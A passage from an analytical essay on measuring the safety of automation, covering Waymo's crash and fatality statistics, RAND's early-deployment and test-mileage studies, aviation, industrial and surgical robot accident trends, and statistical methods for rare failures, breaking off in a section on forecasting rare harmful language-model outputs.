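If every Waymo mile replaced a human mile, there would be 310 fewer crashes. In the survey scenario the total would still fall, but by only about a tenth as much. With the lowest human benchmark, 1.99, the survey scenario would instead produce about 15 more crashes. Whether Waymo reduces total harm can therefore depend more on what its passengers would otherwise have done than on how well its cars drive.

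The survey scenario is probably too pessimistic for Waymo. Respondents said what they would have done without ride-hailing, but someone who can't get a Waymo can usually still call an Uber. The scenario also counts no harm from walking, cycling or carpooling, although a driver can hit a pedestrian and a carpool trip may add miles.

Some of Waymo's early users were already frequent Uber riders. YipitData, which analyzes emailed receipts, identified 268 established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025. They had averaged 18.6 Uber trips each in the first half of that year, 72% more than riders who never used Waymo. Some of their Waymo rides probably replaced Uber rides, but their Uber trips from before they used Waymo don't show how many.

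About 5% of Los Angeles County residents had taken a driverless ride in the past year, according to a University of Southern California survey described in LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*. Use of Uber and Lyft had fallen slightly, but Kyla Thomas, who directs the survey, could only wonder whether Waymo was responsible. Because 91% of respondents traveled by private car, many of Waymo's future passengers there may be people who would otherwise drive. In a city where most people take trains, driverless cars would replace much less human driving.

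Driverless taxis can also replace trips on public transport, which sets a higher safety standard than human driving. Streetsblog USA cites the transport researcher Todd Litman, who reports that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. A driverless taxi that draws people off buses can increase total harm even if it is far safer than a human-driven car, because the bus usually runs anyway.

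### Machines that do new things

Some machines do work that nobody did before. A delivery robot might bring coffee to someone who would otherwise have made it at home, and a drone might inspect a roof every week that a person used to climb once a year. If a machine causes harm at a tenth of the human rate, total harm falls only when more than a tenth of the machine's use replaces human work. If it replaces none, all the harm it causes adds to the total, however reliable it is.

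New uses may still be worth the harm they add. A robot may search parts of a collapsed building that no rescuer could reach, and a driverless taxi may take a blind person to a job they couldn't get to before. The case for these machines depends on such benefits, and comparing their errors with people's doesn't show whether the benefits justify the added harm.

### Kalra and Groves on waiting

In 2017, long before there was much crash data on driverless cars, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, argued in *The Enemy of Good* for deploying the cars early. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios for how quickly the cars might arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect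 Automated Vehicles*.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that deploying autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in nearly all scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term. Over 30 years, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Kalra called waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good" in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

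About 35,200 people died on US roads in 2015. If cars that were 10% safer had done a tenth of all driving, and deaths were spread evenly over the miles, they would have prevented about 350 deaths a year. Each year a country waited to deploy such cars, it would miss that reduction. Kalra and Groves also assumed that cars improve faster once they are in use, so waiting would delay the safer versions too.

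The cars might never become nearly perfect. In 2020 IIHS analyzed more than 5,000 police-reported crashes and concluded that driverless systems would handle many of the situations behind them no better than people do (Claims Journal, 2020). This undermines any promise to end crashes, but it arguably strengthens the case against waiting, since a country that insisted on 90% might have waited forever.

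Public reaction is a bigger problem. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs. A car that is only slightly safer than people will have many more such crashes than one that is far safer. If those crashes lead to a ban, early deployment could delay the better cars it was supposed to bring.

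Waymo cites the RAND study when asked why it doesn't wait for perfection, though its own cars are now well past the 10% mark. They pass the 75% mark for injury crashes on Waymo's figures, but fall short of it for police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study. Kalra and Groves modeled deaths, and Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to settle that comparison.

The early-deployment argument also depends heavily on how much human driving the machines replace when their safety advantage is small. A car that is 10% safer than human drivers reduces total harm only if more than 90% of its miles replace miles people would have driven. A driverless taxi with that safety advantage that ran empty as often as Waymo's cars do would increase crashes even if every passenger would otherwise have driven.

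## What happened to accidents as earlier automation spread?

The case for deploying driverless cars early depends on their becoming safer with use. Airliners, factory robots and surgical robots have been in service long enough to show whether they became safer with use, and whether they improved enough to reduce total harm. Most are less autonomous than a driverless car, since pilots supervise an autopilot and surgeons control the arms of most surgical robots. The number of fatal airliner crashes rose and then fell steeply, US deaths from factory robots stayed roughly level, and reported injuries in robotic surgery grew in step with the number of operations.

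### Airliners

Commercial jets made 998 million flights between 1959 and 2025 and had 645 fatal accidents, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Only 31 of those accidents happened in the last ten years, although airlines flew more in that decade than in any before it.

Aviation safety did not improve steadily. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) found that the rate of hull losses (accidents that destroy an aircraft or leave it not worth repairing) had stayed near 1.5 per million flights for 15 years, while traffic kept growing. FlightGlobal reports that the 1990s had more fatal accidents and more deaths than the 1980s, despite newer aircraft and intense safety campaigns.

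Many people expected fatal airline crashes to become much more frequent. Boeing forecast that fatal hull losses could rise from about 13 a year in the 1980s to between 20 and 25 by 2005, or one every two to three weeks, according to Time's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash*. The Los Angeles Times' *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* gave the same interval in 1991 and noted that crashes could become this frequent even as the accident rate fell. The Independent reported a European Union warning of a crash every week, and Aviation Week's *Safety Tipping Point* recalls the same fear.

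Pierre Jeanniot, then head of the airlines' trade association IATA, expected air traffic to grow by 6–7% a year, which would double it in about 11 years. FlightGlobal reports his warning that rising accident numbers could frighten passengers even if the accident rate stayed the same. The aviation journalist David Learmount reports Jeanniot's view that the public responds to the number of accidents, not the rate.

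The pessimists doubted that the accident rate would fall fast enough because progress had slowed in the 1980s and they feared diminishing returns, as FlightGlobal's *Airline safety is unquestionably getting better* explains. In the United States, the industry had already dealt with the most obvious causes of crashes, leaving rarer crashes with more complex causes, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Air Safety*.

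The forecasts were wrong. Figures from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) imply nine fatal jet accidents in 2005, and the number has fallen further since.

| | Flights per year | Fatal hull losses per year | Per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | about 11 million | 13 | 1.2 |
| 2016–2025 | about 28 million | 2.4 | 0.09 |

The flight numbers are approximate, and the second allows for the drop in traffic during the pandemic. At the 1980s rate, the 35.2 million flights of 2025 would have produced about 41 fatal hull losses, or one every nine days. There were actually four, including an Air India crash that Boeing leaves out of its statistics because investigators haven't yet classified the cause. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which counts a wider range of airliners, still gives an average of only 11.8 fatal accidents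 a year from 2020 through 2024, about one a month.

Slower growth in flights explains a little of the error. Flights increased by about 4% a year between 1995 and 2005. Growth of 6.5% a year would have meant about six million more flights in 2005 but, at that year's accident rate, only two or three more fatal accidents.

For the two periods in the table, the exponent b is about 2.8, well above 1, the value at which total harm stays level as exposure grows. Between Boeing's last two decades it was about 4.6, because flights rose by only 22% while the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. Such a small increase in flying can hardly have caused such a large improvement, so safety seems to have improved with time and effort more than with the number of flights.

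There is less sign of improvement in the last few years. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal, compared with 54 in 2024, seven of them fatal. Its totals are higher than Boeing's partly because they include propeller aircraft. The overall rate in 2025 was 1.32 accidents per million flights, slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* puts the year's deaths at 394, most of them from two accidents. Fatal accidents are so few that the crash of one large aircraft can determine whether a year looks good or bad.

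### How much of the improvement came from automation?

Airbus sorts jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average rate of fatal accidents for each.

| Generation | In service from | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | about 2008 |
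| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and normally block any that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Airbus reports that accidents in which pilots lose control in flight are 91% less frequent in these fourth-generation aircraft than in the third generation.

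The table overstates the effect of technology because its figures come from different periods. Second-generation jets were old by 2008 and had flown with the training, airports and air traffic control of their time. Only the third and fourth generations can be compared over the same years. If third-generation jets had made every flight in 2025, we would expect about five fatal accidents at their rate, compared with about three for the actual mix of aircraft. At the 1980s rate, there would be nearly 40 more fatal accidents a year than there are today, and fly-by-wire can account for only about two of them.

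Third-generation technology may have prevented many more accidents. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in the third generation than in the second, and Airbus credits better navigation displays and terrain warnings. But this equipment mainly tells pilots where they are and leaves them to act, so the drop in crashes is weak evidence for handing control to a machine. Airbus, whose own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, also credits regulation, training and safety culture.

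### Air France 447

Automation has also caused a kind of accident that older aircraft did not have. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and the computers stopped enforcing the limits that normally prevent a stall.

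The probes gave false readings for less than a minute, but one pilot pulled the nose up and the wings lost lift. The aircraft fell for about three and a half minutes. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action.

Crews had dealt with similar losses of airspeed readings before. This one was so dangerous because pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over a complicated problem. French investigators recommended more practice in manual flying at high altitude. The A330 belongs to the generation of aircraft with the lowest accident rate, so a technology can greatly reduce one type of accident overall while creating a new way for it to happen.

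### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, because of a fault shared by every aircraft of the type. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, and Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manuals. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

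The MAX had made only about half a million flights by then, so its two crashes amount to about four per million flights. That is nearly 30 times the average for third-generation jets, the group in which Airbus places the MAX. The crashes were two of the 31 fatal accidents that Boeing counts from 2016 through 2025, but they caused 31% of the deaths on board.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fault, if left uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the growing fleet. The agency sent pilots instructions for handling the problem and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash happened before the new software was ready. Authorities around the world then grounded the MAX, and US regulators kept it on the ground for 20 months.

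Grounding a fleet stops all its flights, so a slow fix costs money but causes no further deaths. The 737 MAX's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and Boeing lists no further hull losses of the MAX through 2025.

### Industrial robots

The 41 deaths that Schneier and Ottenheimer cite come from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne searched a federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description. There were seven deaths in the first six years, then nine, nine, seven and nine in the next four five-year periods.

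The number of robots grew considerably over that time, though the available figures for those years are for sales. US sales of industrial robots were 10,900 in 1998 (*UN World Robot Statistics 1999*) and 22,414 in 2012 (World Robotics, *Executive Summary*, 2013). By 2024, US factories had 393,700 robots in use (International Federation of Robotics, *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio*, 2025). The number of deaths stayed level, so if the number of robots in use doubled between 1998–2002 and 2013–2017, deaths per robot fell by half and b was about 1.

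That conclusion is uncertain because there were only nine deaths in each period. Even if the true rate per robot had not changed, there would be about an 11% chance that at least half of the 18 deaths would fall in the earlier period. However, the census descriptions became more detailed from 2011, which would have made later deaths easier to find and hidden some of the improvement.

The number of robots may also be the wrong measure of exposure. At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A robot behind a fence can run for years without endangering anyone until someone goes inside. A more reliable robot needs fewer visits, so total deaths could fall even if each visit stayed just as dangerous.

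Layne thinks his search probably missed some deaths. An earlier count by his institute, NIOSH, found 61 between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Dawn Castillo, who directed NIOSH's safety research, expected deaths to rise as companies bought more robots and put them to work alongside people.

In Ohio, however, robot-related injury claims have fallen. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, with the yearly number falling by 51% over the period. Claims for injuries that kept people off work for at least eight days fell by 61%. In manufacturing, claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020.

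Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. They couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers, and many of the largest employers are missing from the data because they insure themselves. They also didn't compare robot injuries with other factory injuries, which would have shown whether factories were becoming safer in general. The pandemic may have lowered the figure for 2020.

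### Surgical robots

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analyzed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about robots that surgeons operate from a console. The reports, from 2000 through 2013, included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years.

Between 2006 and 2013, yearly operations rose tenfold and yearly reports rose 32-fold, which gives a b of about −0.5. But most of the reports concern malfunctions, many of which harmed nobody. Injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 on, so b for serious harm was close to 0 and their total grew in proportion to the number of operations.

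Changes in reporting make even this result uncertain. The FDA received reports of 58 deaths and 938 injuries in 2013, nearly two thirds of the 14-year total. The rate by date of operation shows no such jump, so many of the reports must have concerned operations from earlier years. Reports of harm from the latest operations may also have arrived after the study ended.

Only 2% of the reports were voluntary. Manufacturers and distributors sent the rest, and the law requires manufacturers and hospitals to report serious harm. Alemzadeh and colleagues still consider the database incomplete and treat their rates as lower bounds. A report also doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm.

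Newer work hasn't extended the series. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) still takes its overall rate from the 2000–2013 data. It wrongly converts that rate, 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, to 8.3 per 1,000 hours of console time. At the paper's assumed 2.5 hours per operation, the correct figure is about 0.33.

*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, of which 2,084 describe harm to patients. These can't be all the reports, because the FDA received more than 5,000 in 2013 alone. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events from 2017 to 2021, more than half of them hardware failures during surgery.

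The FDA data can't show whether robots reduce net harm, since they don't include comparable operations without robots. Keenan and colleagues cite complication rates for prostate removal of 7.8% with a robot, 11.1% with ordinary keyhole surgery and 17.9% with open surgery. If those patients were otherwise alike, more robotic surgery would mean fewer total complications, even as reports about robots increased. But a 2018 trial found that patients with cervical cancer did worse after keyhole surgery, robotic or not, than after open surgery.

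### Smeed's formula for road deaths

The British statistician Reuben Smeed studied the same question for ordinary cars. In 1949 he compared 20 countries, using data from 1938, and proposed a formula for yearly road deaths D in a country with n vehicles and p people:

D = 0.0003 × (n × p²)^(1/3).

If the population stays the same, deaths grow as the cube root of the number of vehicles. With eight times as many vehicles, deaths double and deaths per vehicle fall by three quarters. When exposure is measured in vehicles, b is 2/3, which is somewhat higher than the estimates for driverless-car crashes but too low for total deaths to fall.

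The formula fitted Britain fairly well for a time. For 1966, when Great Britain had about 13 million vehicles and 53 million people, it gives roughly 10,000 deaths, and the actual number was 7,985. By 2019 the number of vehicles had nearly tripled. The formula gives about 16,400 deaths for that year, but only 1,752 people died. Over those 53 years b was about 2.4. Deaths also fell in many other rich countries as the number of cars grew.

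The formula failed partly because Smeed compared different countries at one point in time. Countries with more cars per person had fewer deaths per car, but a country adding cars won't necessarily follow the same curve.

Critics also object to the usual test of the formula, which plots deaths per vehicle against vehicles per person. The number of vehicles appears in both quantities, so the plot slopes downward even if vehicles have no effect on deaths. Suppose every country had 100 deaths per million people, regardless of how many vehicles it had. A country with twice as many vehicles per person would then have half as many deaths per vehicle, and the plot would fit the formula perfectly with b equal to 1.

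### Did investigations and mandatory fixes reduce the total?

The fall in aviation accidents coincided with independent investigations, shared reports of near misses, and regulators who could order every airline to correct a fault. Schneier and Ottenheimer credit the close study of every airline crash with prompting new technology and procedures. *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents* describes how major US accidents drew attention to safety problems and led to a search for solutions. Such histories can show that a crash led to a new rule, but not how many later crashes the rule prevented.

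These practices seem not to have been enough on their own, because the United States already had all three in the 1980s and early 1990s, when its accident rate was leveling off. ISHN says the industry worried that the public would become unduly alarmed if flights doubled and the accident rate stayed the same, and argues that airlines, manufacturers, pilots and regulators had to work on safety together. In the late 1990s they formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study past accidents and agree on fixes. During the same years airlines were installing terrain warnings and retiring older jets. Since no comparable group of airlines went without these changes, nobody can say how much each contributed.

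The best evidence for mandatory fixes comes from the 737 MAX, which has made several million flights without a crash since it returned to service. At its earlier rate of four crashes per million flights, we would expect eight crashes in just two million flights, and the chance of having none would be about 0.03%. Pilots also received new training, so the software changes may not explain all of the improvement, but the grounding and the changes that followed clearly worked.

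Experience outside aviation is mixed. Manufacturers of surgical robots had to report injuries, yet the rate of serious harm didn't fall. British road deaths fell by more than three quarters without a full public inquiry into each crash, as drivers began wearing seat belts, police enforced drink-driving limits and carmakers built safer cars.

Airlines also had the advantage of slow growth. Since 1995, jet flights have increased by an average of 2.7% a year, so total accidents would fall if the accident rate dropped by more than about 2.6% a year. Driverless-car mileage, by contrast, more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, so companies would have had to cut the crash rate by about 70% in one year to keep the number of crashes level.

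## How can a very rare failure be measured?

Airlines make so many flights that even a few fatal accidents a year give a usable rate. Driverless cars have been used much less. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to estimate its rate of injury crashes to within about 15%, but its cars have been in so few fatal crashes that nobody can yet say with confidence whether their fatal crash rate per mile is higher or lower than that of human drivers.

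A company can test a new machine for only a small part of the distance it will later cover. Suppose a fault kills someone once every 100 million miles. A test of one million miles has about a 1% chance of revealing it. If the company's machines then drive a billion miles a year, the fault will kill about ten people a year. A fault that appears once every 100,000 miles would show up about ten times in the same test, and engineers could correct it before launch. Testing therefore removes common faults and leaves rare ones, which do most of their harm once the machine is in wide use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this shortage of dangerous events the "curse of rarity" in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*.

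### The rule of three

A test without a single failure doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. Under the Poisson model, a machine with failure rate r has a probability of exp(−rn) of getting through n miles without a failure. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

exp(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

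By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, fewer than one such series of trials in 20 would end without a failure. The rule works for any unit of exposure. For example, a surgical robot that completes 300 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to 1%.

By the same reasoning, if a machine drives n miles without a failure and then E miles a year in service, the upper limit on expected failures is 3E/n a year. After 10 million miles without a death, a company that starts driving a billion miles a year can't rule out 300 deaths a year. That limit will rise unless the company's total miles without a death grow as fast as its yearly mileage.

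*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that matching the average human driver in Germany would require fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours of driving. Showing this by test driving would take 300,000 hours without an accident, or 34 years of nonstop driving by one car. Popov and colleagues consider this impractical because of its cost and possible risk to the public.

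Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 and had at least one fatal crash. Even if they had had none, the upper limit on their fatal crash rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The US road death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2015, so even a record with no fatal crashes would barely have shown that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than average.

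### Fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos

On January 19, 2025, a speeding vehicle slammed into a line of cars at a traffic light in San Francisco. It struck six vehicles, including an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area's Shaban reports that a passenger in one of the other cars died, as did a dog. This was the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. (An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but it had a safety operator behind the wheel.)

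On September 14, 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit its left rear corner from behind, according to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the road, where another car struck them. The rider died in the hospital, and police later identified the driver of the other car in connection with a hit-and-run charge.

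On August 7, 2026, an SUV hit a man who was crossing a street in Dallas outside a crosswalk. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the SUV was going about 35 mph and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had detected him from about 150 feet away and had slowed from 24 mph to 5 mph by the time he struck its left rear side. He died in the hospital. The police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* describes the same sequence of events.

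In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026) counts only these three through August 2026. Reyes, whose Texas law firm represents crash victims, says the records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. Federal data for June 2025 through July 2026 contain 1,434 separate crashes of automated driving systems, 1,200 of them involving Waymo. Of these 1,434 crashes, only the one in Tempe was fatal.

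The count may have changed since then. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, left one person with life-threatening injuries.

### How the fatal crashes change the limit

The Dallas crash happened after June 2026, in a city that the 271.3 million miles don't include. Only the San Francisco and Tempe crashes belong with that mileage. With two events, the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would have a 5% chance. If m = rn is the expected number of events,

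exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, so m ≈ 6.3 and r ≈ 6.3/n.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 (actual) | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With two crashes, the upper limit is about double what it would be with none. The lower limit is about 0.13 per 100 million miles, so the highest plausible rate is nearly 18 times the lowest. If Waymo's true rate were 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, it would still have about a 37% chance of having two or fewer such crashes over this distance.

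Including the Dallas crash hardly changes the result. At four million miles a week, Waymo would have driven roughly 305 million miles by the end of August, and three fatal crashes in that distance give an upper limit of about 2.5 per 100 million miles. However, the count should end on a date chosen in advance, because recalculating the rate the day after a death tends to overestimate it.

### Why the human death rate isn't a direct comparison

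The national rate counts deaths, while Waymo's counts crashes. A crash that kills three people adds three to the national count and one to Waymo's, which makes Waymo look better. But when two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, even though two vehicles were in a fatal crash. As with injury crashes, this second mismatch makes Waymo look worse than it should.

Differences in roads and vehicles bias the comparison the other way, in Waymo's favor. The national figure includes motorcycles, heavy trucks, and rural highways, where crashes happen at high speed. Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets, where we would expect fewer deaths per mile whoever was driving.

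Fault is harder to account for. A perfect driver waiting at that San Francisco traffic light would also have been in the crash, so better driving can't eliminate such crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an air bag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Fault seemed mixed or unclear in only four, though a few of the others happened after a Waymo stopped somewhere it shouldn't have.

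If Waymo's driving caused neither of the two deaths, the upper limit for deaths it causes falls back to 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human rate would then have to exclude drivers who were not at fault in their fatal crashes, which would lower it too.

Waymo's figures also leave out crashes in which nothing touches its car. In October 2025, a routing error near the Golden Gate Bridge sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's published rates wouldn't have included the crash even if they had died.

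Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Axios Dallas (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims.

### Kalra and Paddock's estimates

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, used US rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

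| What the driving would show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At its present pace, Waymo covers it in about 16 months.

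Waymo has reached both larger injury thresholds. It passed the first around September 2025, when it had driven 127 million miles according to Understanding AI, and the second by the end of that year. Its injury rate is also below the human benchmark by far more than 20%.

Waymo passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, but that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. With two fatal crashes, the same calculation requires about 580 million miles. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need about 41 more years to reach the 8.8 billion miles required to measure the death rate precisely, or about eight years if it drove five times as much.

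The longest distance in the table is so long because a 20% advantage is hard to detect. If a car's true rate of fatal crashes were 80% below the human rate, a test of about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that the car was safer. Waymo could drive that far in under two years at its current pace, but the human rate used in the comparison must be for roads like Waymo's and count crashes in the same way.

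Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them to the public. Waymo's growth is consistent with this, because the company collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers, when the public was already exposed to whatever risk there was.

### New software and old miles

Engineers keep changing the software in Waymo's cars, but the calculations so far have treated the cars as one machine with a constant failure rate. No number of miles driven before August 2025 could have revealed the school-bus fault, because the update that caused it didn't exist yet.

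The hardware also changes. The recall over flooded roads covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system (NHTSA, 2026), while NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers only the fifth.

Waymo pools its miles across software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. It notes that researchers routinely do the same when studying features such as automatic braking, even combining systems from different manufacturers. Because mileage has grown quickly, recent driving makes up much of the total. Pooling is a sound way to estimate the harm the service has done so far, but less reliable for predicting what next month's software will do.

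Using only recent miles greatly weakens the evidence. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove 92 million miles in its four older cities without a fatal crash, which puts the upper limit on its fatal crash rate at 3.3 per 100 million miles. A software release that has been on every car for a month has been used for about 17 million miles. If nobody has died in that time, the upper limit is about 17 per 100 million miles, some 14 times the US death rate.

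A compromise is to give partial weight to miles driven on old software. Suppose a company has driven 100 million miles on old software and 10 million on new software without a death.

| Weight given to an old mile | Effective miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 110 million | 2.7 |
| Half | 60 million | 5 |
| None | 10 million | 30 |

The right weight depends on how much the update changed the risk of death, and deaths are too rare to measure that change. Engineers can instead check whether more common events, such as minor collisions, have become more frequent. But the school-bus update would probably have passed that check, because the violations it caused didn't lead to any collisions.

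Waymo says it evaluates every new release against its safety criteria before using it. Confidence in a new release therefore depends largely on those tests, including whether they cover the situations in which people die.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

Testers can create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

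Those results suggest that the cars could prevent many deaths, but they don't give a death rate. The test includes only crashes that people had, so it leaves out any that the software might cause in situations human drivers handle easily.

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, propose using a method called importance sampling to estimate the actual crash rate. They start with a simulation of ordinary traffic based on recordings of real driving, then make other road users behave dangerously more often than they really do. To correct for this, they give each crash less weight.

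Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases. It then crashes once per 100 million miles. If the simulator produces a dangerous cut-in every ten miles, the car will crash about 100 times in a million simulated miles. Dangerous cut-ins are 10,000 times as frequent in the simulator as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.01 crashes per million miles, or one per 100 million. Simulating ordinary traffic would take about ten billion miles to produce 100 crashes.

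The correction works for any mixture of situations. Let p(x) be the frequency of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its frequency in the simulator. Then

Σ P(crash in x) × p(x) = Σ P(crash in x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x).

The left side is the real crash rate, and the right side is the average simulator result when each crash is weighted by p(x)/q(x).

This assumes that the traffic model has the right frequencies. If dangerous cut-ins are really twice as common as in the model, the estimated crash rate will be half the true one. Running the simulator for longer will reduce the random error in the estimate but won't correct this one. The simulated drivers also have to react to the driverless car as real people would. If the model leaves out a kind of hazard, even a deadly one, the estimate won't include the crashes it causes.

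The method can also go wrong if testers exaggerate the wrong situations. Suppose the car in the example also has a fault that appears in ordinary traffic, and the simulator leaves such traffic at its normal frequency. A crash from that fault has a weight of 1, so it counts as much as 10,000 cut-in crashes. If one occurs in the million simulated miles, the estimated rate rises a hundredfold. If none occurs, the estimate looks precise but leaves out the fault.

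Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened during ordinary driving, without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. So they add a second test, modeled on a human driving exam, that covers basic skills such as following another car in both normal and risky conditions.

Researchers can also estimate a failure rate from its parts. Popov and colleagues model how often hazards arise and how often a car notices them late or not at all. They still had little data on rare events. They had thousands of examples of some changes in driving conditions, but only two in which a car moving fast through an intersection had to brake while still going fast.

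These models also assume that accidents begin only when something on the road requires the car to brake. In such a model, a Waymo that stops on a freeway for no good reason can't cause an accident.

### Forecasting from extremes

Another approach is to measure how close a machine comes to failing and use the pattern to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. Erik Jones and colleagues did this with language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They were concerned that a model might behave safely in a small trial but still, for example, help someone make a dangerous chemical once people had sent it billions of requests.

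A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so every request has some probability of producing a harmful response. Jones and colleagues estimated that probability for each request in a sample, even when it was tiny, and looked at the highest ones. As the number of requests N grows, the highest probability among them, p, tends to follow

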